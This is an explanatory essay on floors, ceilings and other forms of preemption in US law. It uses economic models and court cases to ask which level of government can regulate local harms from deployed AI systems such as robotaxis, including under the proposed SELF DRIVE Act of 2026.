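# Floors and ceilings in preemption law, and which level of government can respond to local harms from AI systems

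## What do floor and ceiling mean when one government overrides another?

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law. In the United States, federal law can displace state law, and state law can displace city or county law. The higher government can set a minimum, called a floor, and let lower governments demand more, or it can set a limit, called a ceiling, that they may not exceed. Legislatures have used both for decades on matters such as river pollution and pesticide labels. The choice between a floor and a ceiling now matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems drive taxis on city streets and advise landlords on rents, and a city council that hears complaints about them may not have the power to act.

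### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it, whatever their own state's law provides. Federal law therefore prevails over conflicting state law, but the clause doesn't define what counts as a conflict, and most preemption cases are about that question.

Sometimes Congress writes in the statute itself that states may not regulate a subject, or may not regulate it differently. This is called express preemption. The U.S. Supreme Court applied it in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years when he developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, and a Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because the label carried no cancer warning. Federal pesticide law forbids states to impose labeling requirements "in addition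 to or different from" the federal ones, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved the label without a warning. The justices held, by seven votes to two, that federal law barred the claim. Durnell had sued under Missouri's ordinary injury law, not a labeling statute, so the case shows that an express preemption clause can block lawsuits as well as legislation. The two dissenters thought Missouri and Congress both required an adequate warning, so Missouri's requirement was not "different" and federal law did not displace it.

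Even if a federal statute's text does not settle whether it overrides state law, judges can infer that Congress meant it to. *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, follows the courts in dividing this implied preemption into three forms.

*Field preemption* arises when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts infer there is no room for state law. Alien registration is the standard example. In 1941 the Supreme Court struck down a Pennsylvania law that made foreigners register with the state and carry a card, since they already had to register with the federal government. In 2012 it struck down an Arizona law that only made violating the federal registration requirement a state crime as well. Even a state rule that agrees with federal law is invalid inside a preempted field. Other such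 fields include aircraft noise and nuclear safety, but they have limits. The Court let California hold up new nuclear plants over the disposal of spent fuel because it accepted that the state's reasons were economic rather than safety-related.

*Impossibility preemption* applies when nobody could obey both laws. In the Court's hypothetical example, federal law forbids the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state forbids the sale of those with less than 8%, so no seller could lawfully sell one there. Makers of generic drugs have won cases on this ground. Federal law requires them to copy the brand-name label, so they could not add the warnings that injured patients said state law required.

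*Obstacle preemption* is the loosest of the three. It applies when a company could obey both laws, but the state's law would get in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the plaintiffs argued that Honda should have fitted a driver's airbag, which federal rules allowed but did not require. The Court blocked the lawsuit because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraints, partly to hold down costs and partly to let the public get used to airbags, and a verdict for the plaintiffs would have taken that choice away. In 2011, the Court let a lawsuit against Mazda over a rear seatbelt go ahead. Federal rules had offered a choice there too, but the justices did not think the choice had been an important aim.

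So much depends on how much weight judges give to a regulator's reasons, and some judges dislike this. Justice Thomas rejects obstacle preemption and Justice Gorsuch has joined him in calling for its end, though as of 2023 theirs was a minority view. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.*, decided in April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that state law must yield only when it conflicts with the Constitution or a valid federal statute or treaty, which is little help to a company whose best argument is an unwritten federal policy.

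### Cities and their states

A city is in a much weaker position toward its state than a state is toward Congress, because states have their own powers under the Constitution while cities get theirs from the state. In *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907), quoted in the Massachusetts government's *What is Home Rule?*, the Supreme Court called cities "political subdivisions of the State" and held that the state may "at its pleasure" change or withdraw cities' powers, or abolish the cities themselves.

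How much a city may do in the meantime depends on the state. Under Dillon's Rule, which the National League of Cities' *Cities 101 Delegation of Power* traces to an Iowa judge's decisions of 1868, a city may do only what the state has specifically authorised. Under home rule, the state instead grants its cities a general power to run their own affairs. These grants are often ambiguous, and state courts end up deciding their limits, according to the case comment *Pennsylvania Restaurant & Lodging Ass'n v. City of Pittsburgh*. In the case it discusses, Pennsylvania's highest court upheld Pittsburgh's power to require paid sick leave.

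Home rule seldom protects a city from a state legislature determined to override it. Ohio is a fairly typical example. WVXU's *Understanding 'home rule' in Ohio and how it affects cities like Cincinnati* (2026) explains that Ohio cities control matters of local self-government, but when they use their police power (the general power to protect health, safety and welfare), they may not conflict with a state law that applies statewide. Ohio bars its cities from regulating guns, and a court upheld the ban in 2010. A city's deadline for clearing broken-down cars off the road looks like a police-power rule, so it would probably also have to yield to a conflicting statewide law. Florida went further with Key West, whose voters had passed referenda restricting the use of the city's port. The legislature overturned them with a law that, according to *Toward a Democratic Theory of Home Rule* (2023),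 retroactively barred Florida's cities from doing exactly what Key West had done.

Federal statutes often preserve the power of a "State" to regulate, without mentioning cities. The Supreme Court has twice read the word to include them, once for local pesticide ordinances and once for the tow-truck rules of Columbus, Ohio. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the Court reasoned that states commonly exercise their powers through local governments. A city regulating on this basis is using its state's power, which the state can take back. A federal law that leaves room for stricter local rules therefore helps a city only if its state also allows them.

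### Four designs for one stalled car

Suppose a state legislature decides that when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane, the company must move it within 30 minutes. One city, with narrow streets around its hospital, wants a 10-minute deadline. Another, with wide roads and little traffic, would be satisfied with 60 minutes. A shorter deadline is a stricter rule. The legislature can write its law in four ways.

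| Design | What the state enacts | The city that wants 10 minutes | The city that wants 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Companies must clear the car within 30 minutes; cities may demand more speed | May have its rule | May not |
| Ceiling | No city may demand removal in less than 30 minutes | May not | May have its rule |
| Uniform standard | The deadline is 30 minutes everywhere | May not | May not |
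| Preemption without a standard | No city may set a deadline, and the state sets none | May not | May not |

The ceiling in this table limits cities but imposes no duty on companies. If the state also orders every company to clear its cars within 30 minutes, companies must meet that deadline even in a city that allows 60. The ceiling has then become a uniform standard, which is a floor and a ceiling at the same height. Most laws called "ceilings" are uniform standards of this kind. Mermin (2009) concedes in *Preemption*, a guide for public health workers, that "ceiling preemption" is a somewhat misleading name, since such laws generally rule out weaker state rules as well as stronger ones. Buzbee (2007) prefers the term "unitary federal choice" in *Asymmetrical Regulation*.

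A uniform standard and preemption without a standard both forbid a city council to act, but they are quite different for the driver of an ambulance behind the stalled car. A uniform standard sets a deadline and lets some official punish a company for missing it, while preemption without a standard may provide neither.

The Clean Water Act sets a floor, so states may adopt water standards tougher than the federal ones but not looser. One section of the pesticide statute from the Durnell case lets states restrict a pesticide's sale and use more tightly than the EPA does, but requires its label to be the same everywhere. In trucking, Congress preempted state law without setting a standard of its own. In 1994 it barred state laws related to truckers' prices, routes and services because it wanted competition to settle those things. When Maine required delivery companies to check the age of people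 receiving tobacco bought online, the Supreme Court struck the requirement down, reasoning that Congress had meant to leave such matters, "where federally unregulated, to the competitive marketplace."

When a legislature sets a number without saying whether it is a floor or a ceiling, courts have to work out which it meant. Law professor Michael Herz gives an example in *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), in which federal law requires a 50% cut in emissions and New York requires 75%. A factory that meets New York's rule meets both, so in one sense there is no conflict. In another sense there is, because federal officials weighed the costs and stopped at 50%. Similarly, a company that clears the car in 10 minutes has also obeyed the state's 30-minute rule, so it is possible to comply with both. A judge would have to decide whether the state meant 30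 minutes as the least it would accept or as a fair balance between traffic and the company's costs, and the number alone is poor evidence of either.

### Savings clauses

Legislatures can avoid that guesswork with a savings clause, which lists the state or local laws, or the lawsuits, that a statute does not preempt. Duke University's *Understanding Federal Preemption* describes a floor as an express preemption clause combined with a savings clause for stricter state rules. Other savings clauses preserve existing legal remedies or provide that obeying the federal standard does not excuse a company from liability under state law.

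Savings clauses protect state law less than they appear to. The federal car safety statute forbids states to enforce vehicle safety standards that differ from the federal ones, but its savings clause provides that complying with a federal standard does not exempt anyone from common-law liability, which courts impose in injury suits. In *Geier*, the justices relied partly on the savings clause to hold that the express ban did not cover the airbag claim. They still held the claim preempted because it was an obstacle to federal policy, and the savings clause did not prevent that form of preemption.

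Small differences in wording also affect how courts decide cases. The Congressional Research Service notes that a ban on state "requirements" normally covers injury suits, while the ban on "a law or regulation" in the federal boat safety statute did not. Under federal railroad law, states lose their power to regulate a safety subject only when the federal government adopts rules "covering" it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) describes a case about a collision at a crossing, in which the Supreme Court allowed a claim about inadequate warning devices but barred one about the train's speed, because a federal rule already dealt fully with speed but not with the warning devices.

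The newest of these cases is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026). Shawn Montgomery was sitting in his tractor-trailer at the side of an Illinois road when another truck hit it, and he lost a leg. He sued, among others, the broker that had chosen the trucking company, alleging that it should have heeded the company's poor safety rating. The 1994 trucking law bars a wide range of state rules on truckers and brokers, but it preserves the states' safety authority "with respect to motor vehicles". Federal appeals courts had split over whether that phrase protects a suit against a broker, who does not operate the trucks. All nine justices held that it does, since choosing a trucking company concerns the trucks it will send. Justice Kavanaugh agreed but thought the case closer than the main opinion suggested, because "with respect to" can be read broadly or narrowly.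 A neighbouring part of the statute, on brokers' business within a single state, contains no safety exception. The Court could find no obvious reason for the difference, but Justice Barrett wrote that it was better to live with the mystery than to rewrite the statute.

The stalled car would raise a similar dispute. If a state barred local rules on "the operation of autonomous vehicles" but still allowed local rules on "parking and towing", a city's 10-minute deadline for removing a stalled car would have a fair chance of surviving. If the state allowed only local "traffic laws that apply to all vehicles", a deadline written for driverless cars alone would probably be preempted.

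### Deployed agents and local harm

A deployed AI agent is an AI system that acts in the world with little step-by-step human direction, such as a robotaxi, a delivery robot or a program that sets rents. The developer is the company that builds it, and the deployer is the company or person that puts it to use. The two may be the same firm or may be in different states. A local harm is one that falls mostly within one city or neighbourhood, like a blocked fire engine or drone noise over a street.

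Harms felt in a single town can have very different causes. When a robotaxi blocks a street and delays a fire engine, everything happens in the city. The city can send someone to look, and a rule about what the car must do there need not change anything elsewhere. If a chatbot that a company runs from another state gives dangerous advice to a teenager, the family, school and hospital are local, but the conduct that a rule would have to change is not. The same chatbot also talks to people in every other town, so a city ordinance about it would either reach far beyond the city or force the company to build a separate version for one place.

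Courts already face a similar dispute over climate change. Boulder County, Colorado, is among the local governments that have sued in state court over its effects, which cause damage in Boulder even though greenhouse gases come from everywhere. Bomboy (2026), in *Climate change lawsuit to kick off Supreme Court's next term*, describes the federal preemption questions that the justices scheduled for argument in October 2026.

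Many AI systems are less local than a robotaxi but more local than a chatbot. A rent-setting program may run on servers a thousand miles away, but the landlords who use it own buildings in the city, so a local rule can reach the deployer even where it cannot easily reach the developer. Even a robotaxi is not purely local. If a car stalls because of a flaw in the fleet's shared software, the city can order that car off the road in 10 minutes, but the flaw has to be fixed where the developer writes its code.

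## When does a floor or a ceiling serve better in theory?

Floors and ceilings mirror each other in simple arithmetic, but Buzbee argued in 2007 that choosing between them involves more than deciding whether lax cities or strict ones are the greater worry. After Congress sets a floor, state officials, city councils and juries can keep examining the problem and demanding more, whereas a ceiling prevents this and leaves the federal decision in place until someone in Washington reopens it.

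### Three cities

Suppose three cities want driverless-car rules with strictness levels of 2, 5 and 8, where higher is stricter. A city under a rule of any other level than the one it wants suffers a loss equal to the square of the difference. Each distinct rule also adds a cost F for writing it, enforcing it and running a fleet that obeys it, and the size of F can only be found by measurement.

| Design | Rules in the three cities | Loss from mismatch | Distinct rules | Total if F = 4 | Total if F = 9 | Total if F = 14 |
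|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preemption | 2, 5, 8 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 27 | 42 |
| Floor at 5 | 5, 5, 8 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 27 | 37 |
| Ceiling at 5 | 2, 5, 5 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 27 | 37 |
| Uniform standard of 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 27 | 32 |

All four designs tie when F is 9. When F is lower, the legislature does best to leave the cities alone, and when F is higher, it does best to impose a uniform 5. A floor or a ceiling at 5 is never the single best choice here, because the legislature in this table has found the right middle level and no city's rule affects anyone outside the city. Floors and ceilings become useful when one of those assumptions fails.

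Suppose the legislature underrates the danger and settles on 2. A ceiling at 2 costs the middle city 9 and the strict city 36, for a loss of 45. A floor at 2 costs nothing, since every city already wants at least that much. If the legislature settles on 8 instead, the floor loses 45 and the ceiling loses nothing. A uniform standard loses 45 both times. (A ceiling at 2 does leave companies with one rule to follow where a floor at 2 leaves three, but that saving makes up for the loss only if F is above 22.5.)

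So the choice depends partly on how likely each mistake is and how long it would last. If a legislature is twice as likely to choose 2 as 8, a ceiling loses 30 on average and a floor loses 15. Cities can make up for a floor of 2 themselves at the next council meeting, but only the legislature can fix a ceiling of 2 or a floor of 8.

### Which mistake is likelier, and who corrects it

Buzbee argues for floors because a lone regulator often gets things wrong. Agencies and legislatures are slow to reopen old decisions, companies know more about their products than officials do, and the facts change after a rule is final. An industry can also gain enough influence over its regulator that the regulator serves the industry's interests (regulatory capture). Several of these problems could leave a standard too strict as easily as too lax.

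The lean towards laxity comes from politics. Buzbee's *State Greenhouse Gas Regulation, Federal Climate Change Legislation, and the Preemption Sword* (2009) discusses a climate bill then before Congress, which would have set a falling national cap on greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade allowances to pollute. Buzbee expected lawmakers to set the cap too high to win votes. They had already dropped plans to auction the allowances, which most policy analysts preferred, and decided to give them away. Buzbee's *Preemption Hard Look Review, Regulatory Interaction, and the Quest for Stewardship* (2009) adds that an industry that asks for preemption is inherently asking for less regulation. If so, a legislature that grants the request is more likely to choose 2 than 8.

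Sometimes, though, industry helps make a uniform standard too strict. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that when one large state threatens to regulate alone, national producers may support a federal rule that has little else to recommend it. Its example is the federal water-saving standard for toilets, which spared manufacturers differing local ordinances but would probably fail a cost-benefit test.

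Free-market writers argue more directly against Buzbee that finality is the whole purpose of a ceiling, because a manufacturer can plan around one settled rule. Buzbee replies that whether overlapping rules cause harm is a question of fact, and that courts should make an agency prove the harm, after public comment, before they let the agency displace state law. He has some reason to be suspicious of agencies' claims. In 2008 the majority staff of a House committee reported that career staff at the Food and Drug Administration had objected that the agency's new claims in favour of preemption were unsound, while political appointees pressed for them.

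Floors and ceilings also differ in who will press to correct them. A company harmed by an overly strict floor has lawyers, records of the cost, and a strong reason to go to the legislature, while residents harmed by an overly lax ceiling are usually scattered and may not know that the ceiling is the reason their council did nothing. This favours floors, though less than it first appears, since a large company may be happy with a strict floor that its smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

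Floors also limit what cities can learn. If a state forbids cities from giving companies 60 minutes to move a stalled car, no city there can test whether 60 minutes does harm, so any evidence that the floor is too strict has to come from elsewhere.

Buzbee also can't count on other institutions staying active under a federal floor. The law professor Jonathan Adler, in *When Is Two a Crowd?* (2007), described how a floor could leave a state with less protection than if Congress had done nothing. Demand for environmental protection grows as a society becomes richer and learns more. If Congress sets a floor early, a state has little reason to start its own programme. Years later its voters may want more protection than the floor provides, but the extra benefit may no longer cover the cost of building a programme from nothing. In the example, a city that would have paid to go from no rule to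 8 may not pay to go from 5 to 8.

Adler allows that a floor can also encourage state regulation, by drawing public attention to a problem or by making it cheaper for states to write their own rules. He found the history of wetlands protection consistent with crowding out, but not enough to establish it. So crowding out is a possibility to look for, and it gives no general reason to prefer ceilings. Under a uniform standard, the state could not go from 5 to 8 even if its voters were willing to pay.

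### When a rule affects people outside the city

The biggest omission from the three-city example is spillovers. Suppose each city's lax rules also harm its neighbours, so that the best levels for everyone together are 4, 7 and 10, two points stricter than each city would choose for itself. With no preemption, the cities still pick 2, 5 and 8, and the total loss is 12. A floor at 5 reduces the loss to 9 and leaves fewer distinct rules, so it now beats no preemption whatever F is. It also beats the best uniform standard, which is 7 and has a loss of 18, as long as F is below 9. A ceiling at 5 raises the loss to 33.

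If the burden of strictness falls on outsiders instead, the best levels are 0, 3 and 6. The loss is then 9 with the ceiling at 5, 33 with the floor at 5, and 12, as before, with no preemption. The better choice between a floor and a ceiling depends on whether local decisions are too lax or too strict.

Glicksman and Levy (2007), in *A Collective Action Perspective on Ceiling Preemption by Federal Environmental Regulation*, developed this idea into a framework for legislators and judges. A collective action problem arises when each state does what is sensible for itself and all end up worse off. For each of the five usual reasons for federal environmental law, they asked whether it implies that states will regulate too little or too much.

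Three of the reasons concern states regulating too little. States may let pollution drift over the border, they may lack the money and staff to regulate well, and they may lower their standards to attract industry, which is known as a race to the bottom. Each of these justifies a floor but not normally a ceiling, because a state that chooses to be stricter than the floor does not have the problem that worried Congress. Glicksman and Levy make an exception for cases where the federal government is bargaining with a foreign country or a large polluter and separate state action would weaken its position.

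The other two reasons can support a ceiling. One is the need for a uniform product. When Congress considered car emissions in 1967, a House committee noted that manufacturers could build every car to the strictest state's standard, but objected that buyers everywhere would then pay for a benefit felt in one part of the country. The other is that each state wants necessary but unpleasant facilities built somewhere else ("not in my back yard"). By the late 1970s only South Carolina, Nevada and Washington had sites for low-level radioactive waste, and every other state was content with that. A federal law meant to share the burden would be pointless if a state could block any site by setting impossible safety conditions.

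Local protectionism has the same structure. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing the national bank, partly because Maryland would collect the whole benefit while people in every state bore the burden. A city council that writes safety rules to keep a new competitor away from local firms is in a similar position. Minnesota's ban on plastic milk containers, which the Supreme Court upheld, also burdened outsiders, but Glicksman and Levy observe that in such cases the state's own producers and shoppers bear some of the burden, which gives its politicians a reason for restraint.

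A company can argue under nearly any environmental statute that a stricter state rule upsets a federal balance, as in Herz's emissions example. Glicksman and Levy think courts should reject this argument and infer a ceiling only where uniformity, or overcoming local refusals, was a central purpose of the statute. This seems right on their own logic, since otherwise courts could turn any floor into a ceiling after the fact.

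The economist Wallace Oates, in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (2001), sorted problems by how far the harm travels. Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so the central government should set the limit. The effects of drinking water quality are almost entirely local, so each place should choose its own standard. Letting each place choose does at least as well as any uniform level when there are no spillovers and no savings from central provision, a result called the decentralization theorem. (The three-city table shows a simple case, in which having no preemption loses nothing when F is zero.) Most problems cause some harm at home and some next door. For these, Oates thinks the best pattern is still different standards in different places, but local governments left alone will not produce it.

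Oates also examined the race to the bottom. In the simplest economic models, small local governments that compete for business set efficient standards, because a council that cares about its residents will not give up clean air for less than it is worth to them. These models assume that a local government can charge companies and residents separately for the services each uses. If it can tax only businesses, it has a reason to relax its rules to keep them, and standards end up too lax. Adler (2013) sees the threat that businesses will leave as a healthy check on excessive regulation. Both effects are real, and theory alone does not show which is larger for a given industry.

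Banzhaf and Chupp (2010), in *Heterogeneous Harm vs. Spatial Spillovers*, measured the trade-off for air pollution from American power plants. They simulated the electricity industry, the spread of its pollution and the resulting damage under three policies. A policy tailored perfectly to each state would bring $59.7 billion in benefits. Letting each state consider only its own residents would lose 31.5% of that, or nearly $19 billion, while the best single national price on pollution would lose 0.2%.

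This result is striking because the benefit of cutting pollution differed between states by a factor of 5.7, so a single price was exactly right for few of them. Banzhaf and Chupp give two reasons for it. First, so much pollution crossed state lines that ignoring it was a larger error than setting one price for every state. Second, further cuts were already expensive at the strict uniform level, so power companies would hardly change their emissions if the price was somewhat wrong for their state.

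Drinking water is the opposite case, because spillovers are slight and small water systems pay much more per household. An earlier study that Banzhaf and Chupp describe found that a uniform rule could cost some households up to $774 a year.

The uniform price in the simulation is also the best one a well-informed government could choose. A price that came out of the bargaining Buzbee describes would do worse, and the actual federal policy of the time cut pollution much too little. Among harms from AI, a robotaxi blocking a street is like the drinking water case, while a software flaw shared by the whole fleet is like the air pollution case.

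### Expertise, and the difference between a state and a city

Another argument for central rules is that small governments do not know enough to write good ones. Esty (1996), in *Revitalizing Environmental Federalism*, stressed that environmental policy needs sophisticated technical analysis, which many smaller jurisdictions cannot afford, and that this work has large economies of scale. It would be wasteful for fifty states to repeat the same toxicology. Glicksman and Levy accept this but deny that it supports preemption, because the federal government can do the research and give the results to the states, which can then regulate as they like. They add that if better federal resources were enough to justify displacing the states, the same reasoning would apply to almost everything governments do. Oates likewise wants the central government to pay for research and give guidance to state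 and local governments.

Governments also gain expertise by experimenting. In *Environmental Federalism*, Oates says state and local emissions-trading schemes showed that trading could work and exposed faults in its design. He doubts that the United States would have adopted its successful national programme against acid rain in 1990 without them. A uniform standard imposed in the 1970s could have prevented those experiments.

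Most of this literature treats states and cities together. In *Preemption Conflation*, Decker (2012) argues that Congress should consider them separately, and finds from a review of thirteen federal environmental and safety statutes that it already does so occasionally and unsystematically. States have the advantage where Congress wants to limit variation, since there are only fifty of them, compared with roughly 40,000 counties, towns and cities, and judges worry that if they spare one local law, other localities will copy it. States also have more staff, a slower legislative process and more competing interests taking part in it. Cities have the advantage where a harm depends on the site, where Congress wants experiments, or where it needs local partners to carry out a programme. The exception for local hazards in federal rail law tries to allow for site-specific harms. If Congress has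 found the best standard, or mainly wants to stop places from pushing burdens onto others, the choice between states and cities hardly matters.

Decker usually wants Congress to make clear that both state and city laws survive, and she seldom recommends sparing city laws while blocking state ones. But she thinks Congress could also protect a city from its own state if it said so plainly. The Supreme Court has left some room for this. In 1985 it let a South Dakota county rely on a federal statute against a state law that limited how the county could spend federal money. In 2004 it refused to read a federal telecommunications law as overriding Missouri's ban on town-run telephone services, partly because Congress had not been clear enough.

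### Information and incentives

When people argue that one level of government has better information than another, they may mean that it notices a harm sooner, can trace the cause, or knows the fix. These abilities often don't go together. If a stalled robotaxi blocks a fire engine, the crew notices at once, but the company holds the records of what the car detected, and few cities employ engineers who can read them. In an injury suit, a court can order the company to produce some of those records. *The Regulation–Common Law Feedback Loop in Nonpreemptive Regimes* (2009), a chapter in a book that Buzbee edited, treats state courts as a complement to agencies, which set their standards and permit conditions in advance. The developer is most likely to know the fix, although a government that collects reports from many cities can at least see which fleets have solved the problem.

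A government needs only as much of this knowledge as its rule calls for. To set a 10-minute deadline for removing stalled cars, a council has to know that they are blocking its streets and roughly how fast a crew can reach them. To require a change in the software, it would have to understand why the cars stall and how to prevent that. A city may therefore be able to write the first rule well but not the second.

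Incentives also depend on who bears the harm, who gains from the industry, and whom the industry lobbies. Esty notes that regulators tend to ignore harms outside their own borders, so a city has the strongest reason to act on a harm that stays within it, and a legislator from the far end of the state has little. A state that hosts a developer's headquarters gains jobs and tax revenue, while some of the blocked streets are in other states. A city with many taxi drivers has the opposite bias, toward strict rules, because they protect its own voters while the company's shareholders live elsewhere.

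It is harder to tell whether lobbying is a reason for a floor or a ceiling. A company would rather persuade one legislature than hundreds of councils, which is a reason to be suspicious when it asks for preemption. But Glicksman and Levy point out that public interest groups may lack the money to fight in fifty states, so a single national contest can suit them too. Decker warns that one rich interest may face no opposition in a small city, while others would oppose it in a state capital.

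## Who sets the rules for self-driving cars?

Three levels of government have long shared the regulation of ordinary cars. Federal officials regulate the vehicle, including its brakes, lights and seatbelts. States regulate the driver through licences, insurance and a traffic code. Cities manage the streets as far as their state allows, by setting parking rules, running traffic signals and closing roads for parades and fires.

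This division depends on the driver and the car being separate. If a car runs a red light because its brakes failed, the fault is in equipment the federal government regulates. If the driver was looking at a phone, the state can fine the driver or take away their licence. In a driverless car, software that is part of the vehicle decides whether to stop. A rule that cars must pull over for a fire engine is then both a traffic law and a requirement for how a company designs its product.

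Federal and local officials may also view a stalled car differently. When an automated driving system cannot continue a trip, it brings the car to what engineers call a minimal risk condition. The main self-driving bill in Congress defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. A car that stops in a traffic lane could meet that definition while blocking a fire crew.

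Federal regulators are moving into an area that used to belong to the states. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, a subject that state traffic codes cover for human drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle standards, is also dropping rules that assume a human at the wheel. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes one such proposal. Until the old rules are removed, a company whose cars do not meet them needs an exemption. In September 2026, NHTSA was investigating Tesla's Cybercab robotaxis in Austin because, according to Techdirt, Tesla had refused to go through the exemption process.

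### The Vehicle Safety Act

The basic federal statute is the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, whose preemption rule is now at 49 U.S.C. § 30103. Once a federal safety standard is in effect, a state or city may have its own standard for "the same aspect of performance" only if the two are identical. The one exception is that a government may require higher performance from vehicles it obtains for its own use, so a city buying driverless buses could require them to exceed the federal standard.

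The rule applies only where NHTSA has set a standard. No federal standard yet covers how an automated system drives, so states can require permits and tests. NHTSA could fill much of this gap without a new law from Congress. If it issued a standard on how automated cars detect and respond to emergency vehicles, a state's technical standard on the same subject would be preempted unless it matched the federal one.

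A traffic law that requires every driver to yield to a siren would be harder to classify. A court would probably treat it as a rule of the road and not find it preempted, because it applies to all drivers and sets no performance standard for the car. But if a state fined a developer each time its software broke that law, the developer would have to change the software, and it could argue that the state was regulating the vehicle's performance.

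### When a federal minimum limits a jury

The statute's savings clause for injury suits is in the same section. In *Geier*, the U.S. Supreme Court read it as protecting suits that seek more safety than "a federal regulation intended to provide a floor" requires. It is hard to tell which regulations are floors, and two cases about the same federal standard reached opposite results.

The 1984 version of the standard, at issue in *Geier*, let carmakers choose among airbags, automatic seatbelts and other restraints that work without any action by the passenger. The Department of Transportation had earlier approved a device that kept a car from starting until the occupant buckled up. The public disliked it so much that Congress stepped in, and the department feared a similar reaction to compulsory airbags. It also worried that airbags could injure children, and it hoped that a mix of systems would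 show which worked best. Because the choice served these aims, it became a ceiling on what a jury could demand.

The other case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011). In 2002 another vehicle struck the Williamson family's minivan head on. Thanh Williamson, who had only a lap belt in a rear aisle seat, died, while Delbert and Alexa Williamson, who were wearing lap-and-shoulder belts, survived. The 1989 version of the standard let carmakers fit either kind of belt in that seat, and the California courts threw out the family's suit because they thought *Geier* required them to.

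The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts. Regulators in 1989 believed that shoulder belts were safer and had no interest in a mix. They left carmakers the choice mainly because they thought the better belt would cost too much in those seats. Justice Breyer, who had also written *Geier*, pointed out that most safety rules involve some judgement about cost, and that if this were enough to block a lawsuit, every federal standard would become a maximum. By the same reasoning, 50% would not be a ceiling in Herz's emissions example merely because officials weighed the costs and stopped there.

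Justice Sotomayor added that a choice between options should block a suit only if the agency's safety goal depends on companies having that choice. Justice Thomas agreed with the result but rejected the majority's method. He thought the only difference between the two cases was the majority's "psychoanalysis" of officials who had written the rules decades before, and he would have applied the savings clause as written. His complaint has some practical force, because a company or an injured person cannot tell from the text of a standard whether a jury may require more than the standard does. In both cases the Court also gave weight to the government's current view of its own regulation, which gives the administration in office some influence over who can sue.

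Suppose NHTSA adopts a standard that lets developers decide where a stranded car should stop. The same wording could lead to different results in court, depending on why NHTSA left the choice open. If it explains that it wants companies to try different methods so that it can learn which is safest, a person hurt because a car stopped in a live lane may lose under *Geier*. If it leaves the choice open only because a detailed rule would be expensive, the suit should go ahead under *Williamson*.

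### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390) on 5 February 2026. It would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of self-driving vehicles, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Earlier versions of the bill had failed.

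The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would require a company to develop a safety case before selling an automated driving system or a vehicle that has one. A safety case is a set of claims, backed by argument and evidence, that the system will not pose an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. It would describe the sensors, brakes and backup systems, the conditions in which the car is designed to drive, and the company's methods for judging its performance. It would also explain how the car meets a list of competencies, including detecting pedestrians and emergency vehicles and complying with state and local traffic law. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to write a formal safety standard containing these requirements.

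The company would certify its own work and hand over the safety case only if NHTSA asked. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, objected to this at a House hearing in January. Sidley noted that federal vehicle standards must be objective, but the competencies depend on words such as "appropriately" and "sufficient", which a company and a regulator could interpret differently in good faith.

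States and cities could no longer prohibit a manufacturer, "in whole or in part", from making, selling, importing or introducing into interstate commerce an automated vehicle for which it has developed a safety case. The manufacturer would have this protection even if NHTSA had not approved or read the safety case. Until NHTSA writes its standard, the clause would come close to preempting state and local rules without a federal standard to replace them, although the agency would keep its existing powers to investigate defects.

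The list of protected activities does not include driving the car on a public road. Sidley thinks this may let states keep regulating vehicles already in use, for example by revoking an operating licence, though it also expects the bill to override much of what states and cities now do. Robotaxis are harder to classify because a company such as Waymo runs its cars itself instead of selling them to passengers. A state that refuses the company a permit to carry passengers has not banned a sale, but the company would argue that the state has prohibited the robotaxi "in part" by preventing anyone from using it. A court would have to settle this, and California's permit system would depend on the ruling. The clause also protects only manufacturers, so a rule aimed at a taxi firm that deploys another company's cars would be more likely to survive.

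States and cities would also lose the power to make manufacturers report serious crashes to them. Instead, companies would report to a national repository within 30 days of the crash or 10 days of learning about it, whichever was later. State and local transport agencies could see the reports but would have to protect the companies' confidential business information. California's original rules gave companies 10 days to report a collision.

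This ban covers only crashes that involve a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment, a tow or a collision with someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist. If a robotaxi blocks a fire engine without touching anything, the national repository would not record the event, and a state could still demand a report of it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked at the hearing for data on unexpected stops and how they affect first responders.

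The bill would preserve state and local authority over traffic laws, vehicle registration, inspections, insurance, congestion management, environmental rules and general consumer protection. It names local authority explicitly, which federal statutes often don't. The authority over congestion could be valuable to a city. A council that capped the number of empty robotaxis downtown at rush hour could claim to be managing congestion, and the company would reply that the cap prohibits its cars in part. The council would have the stronger argument, because the bill provides that nothing in its preemption paragraph limits authority over congestion.

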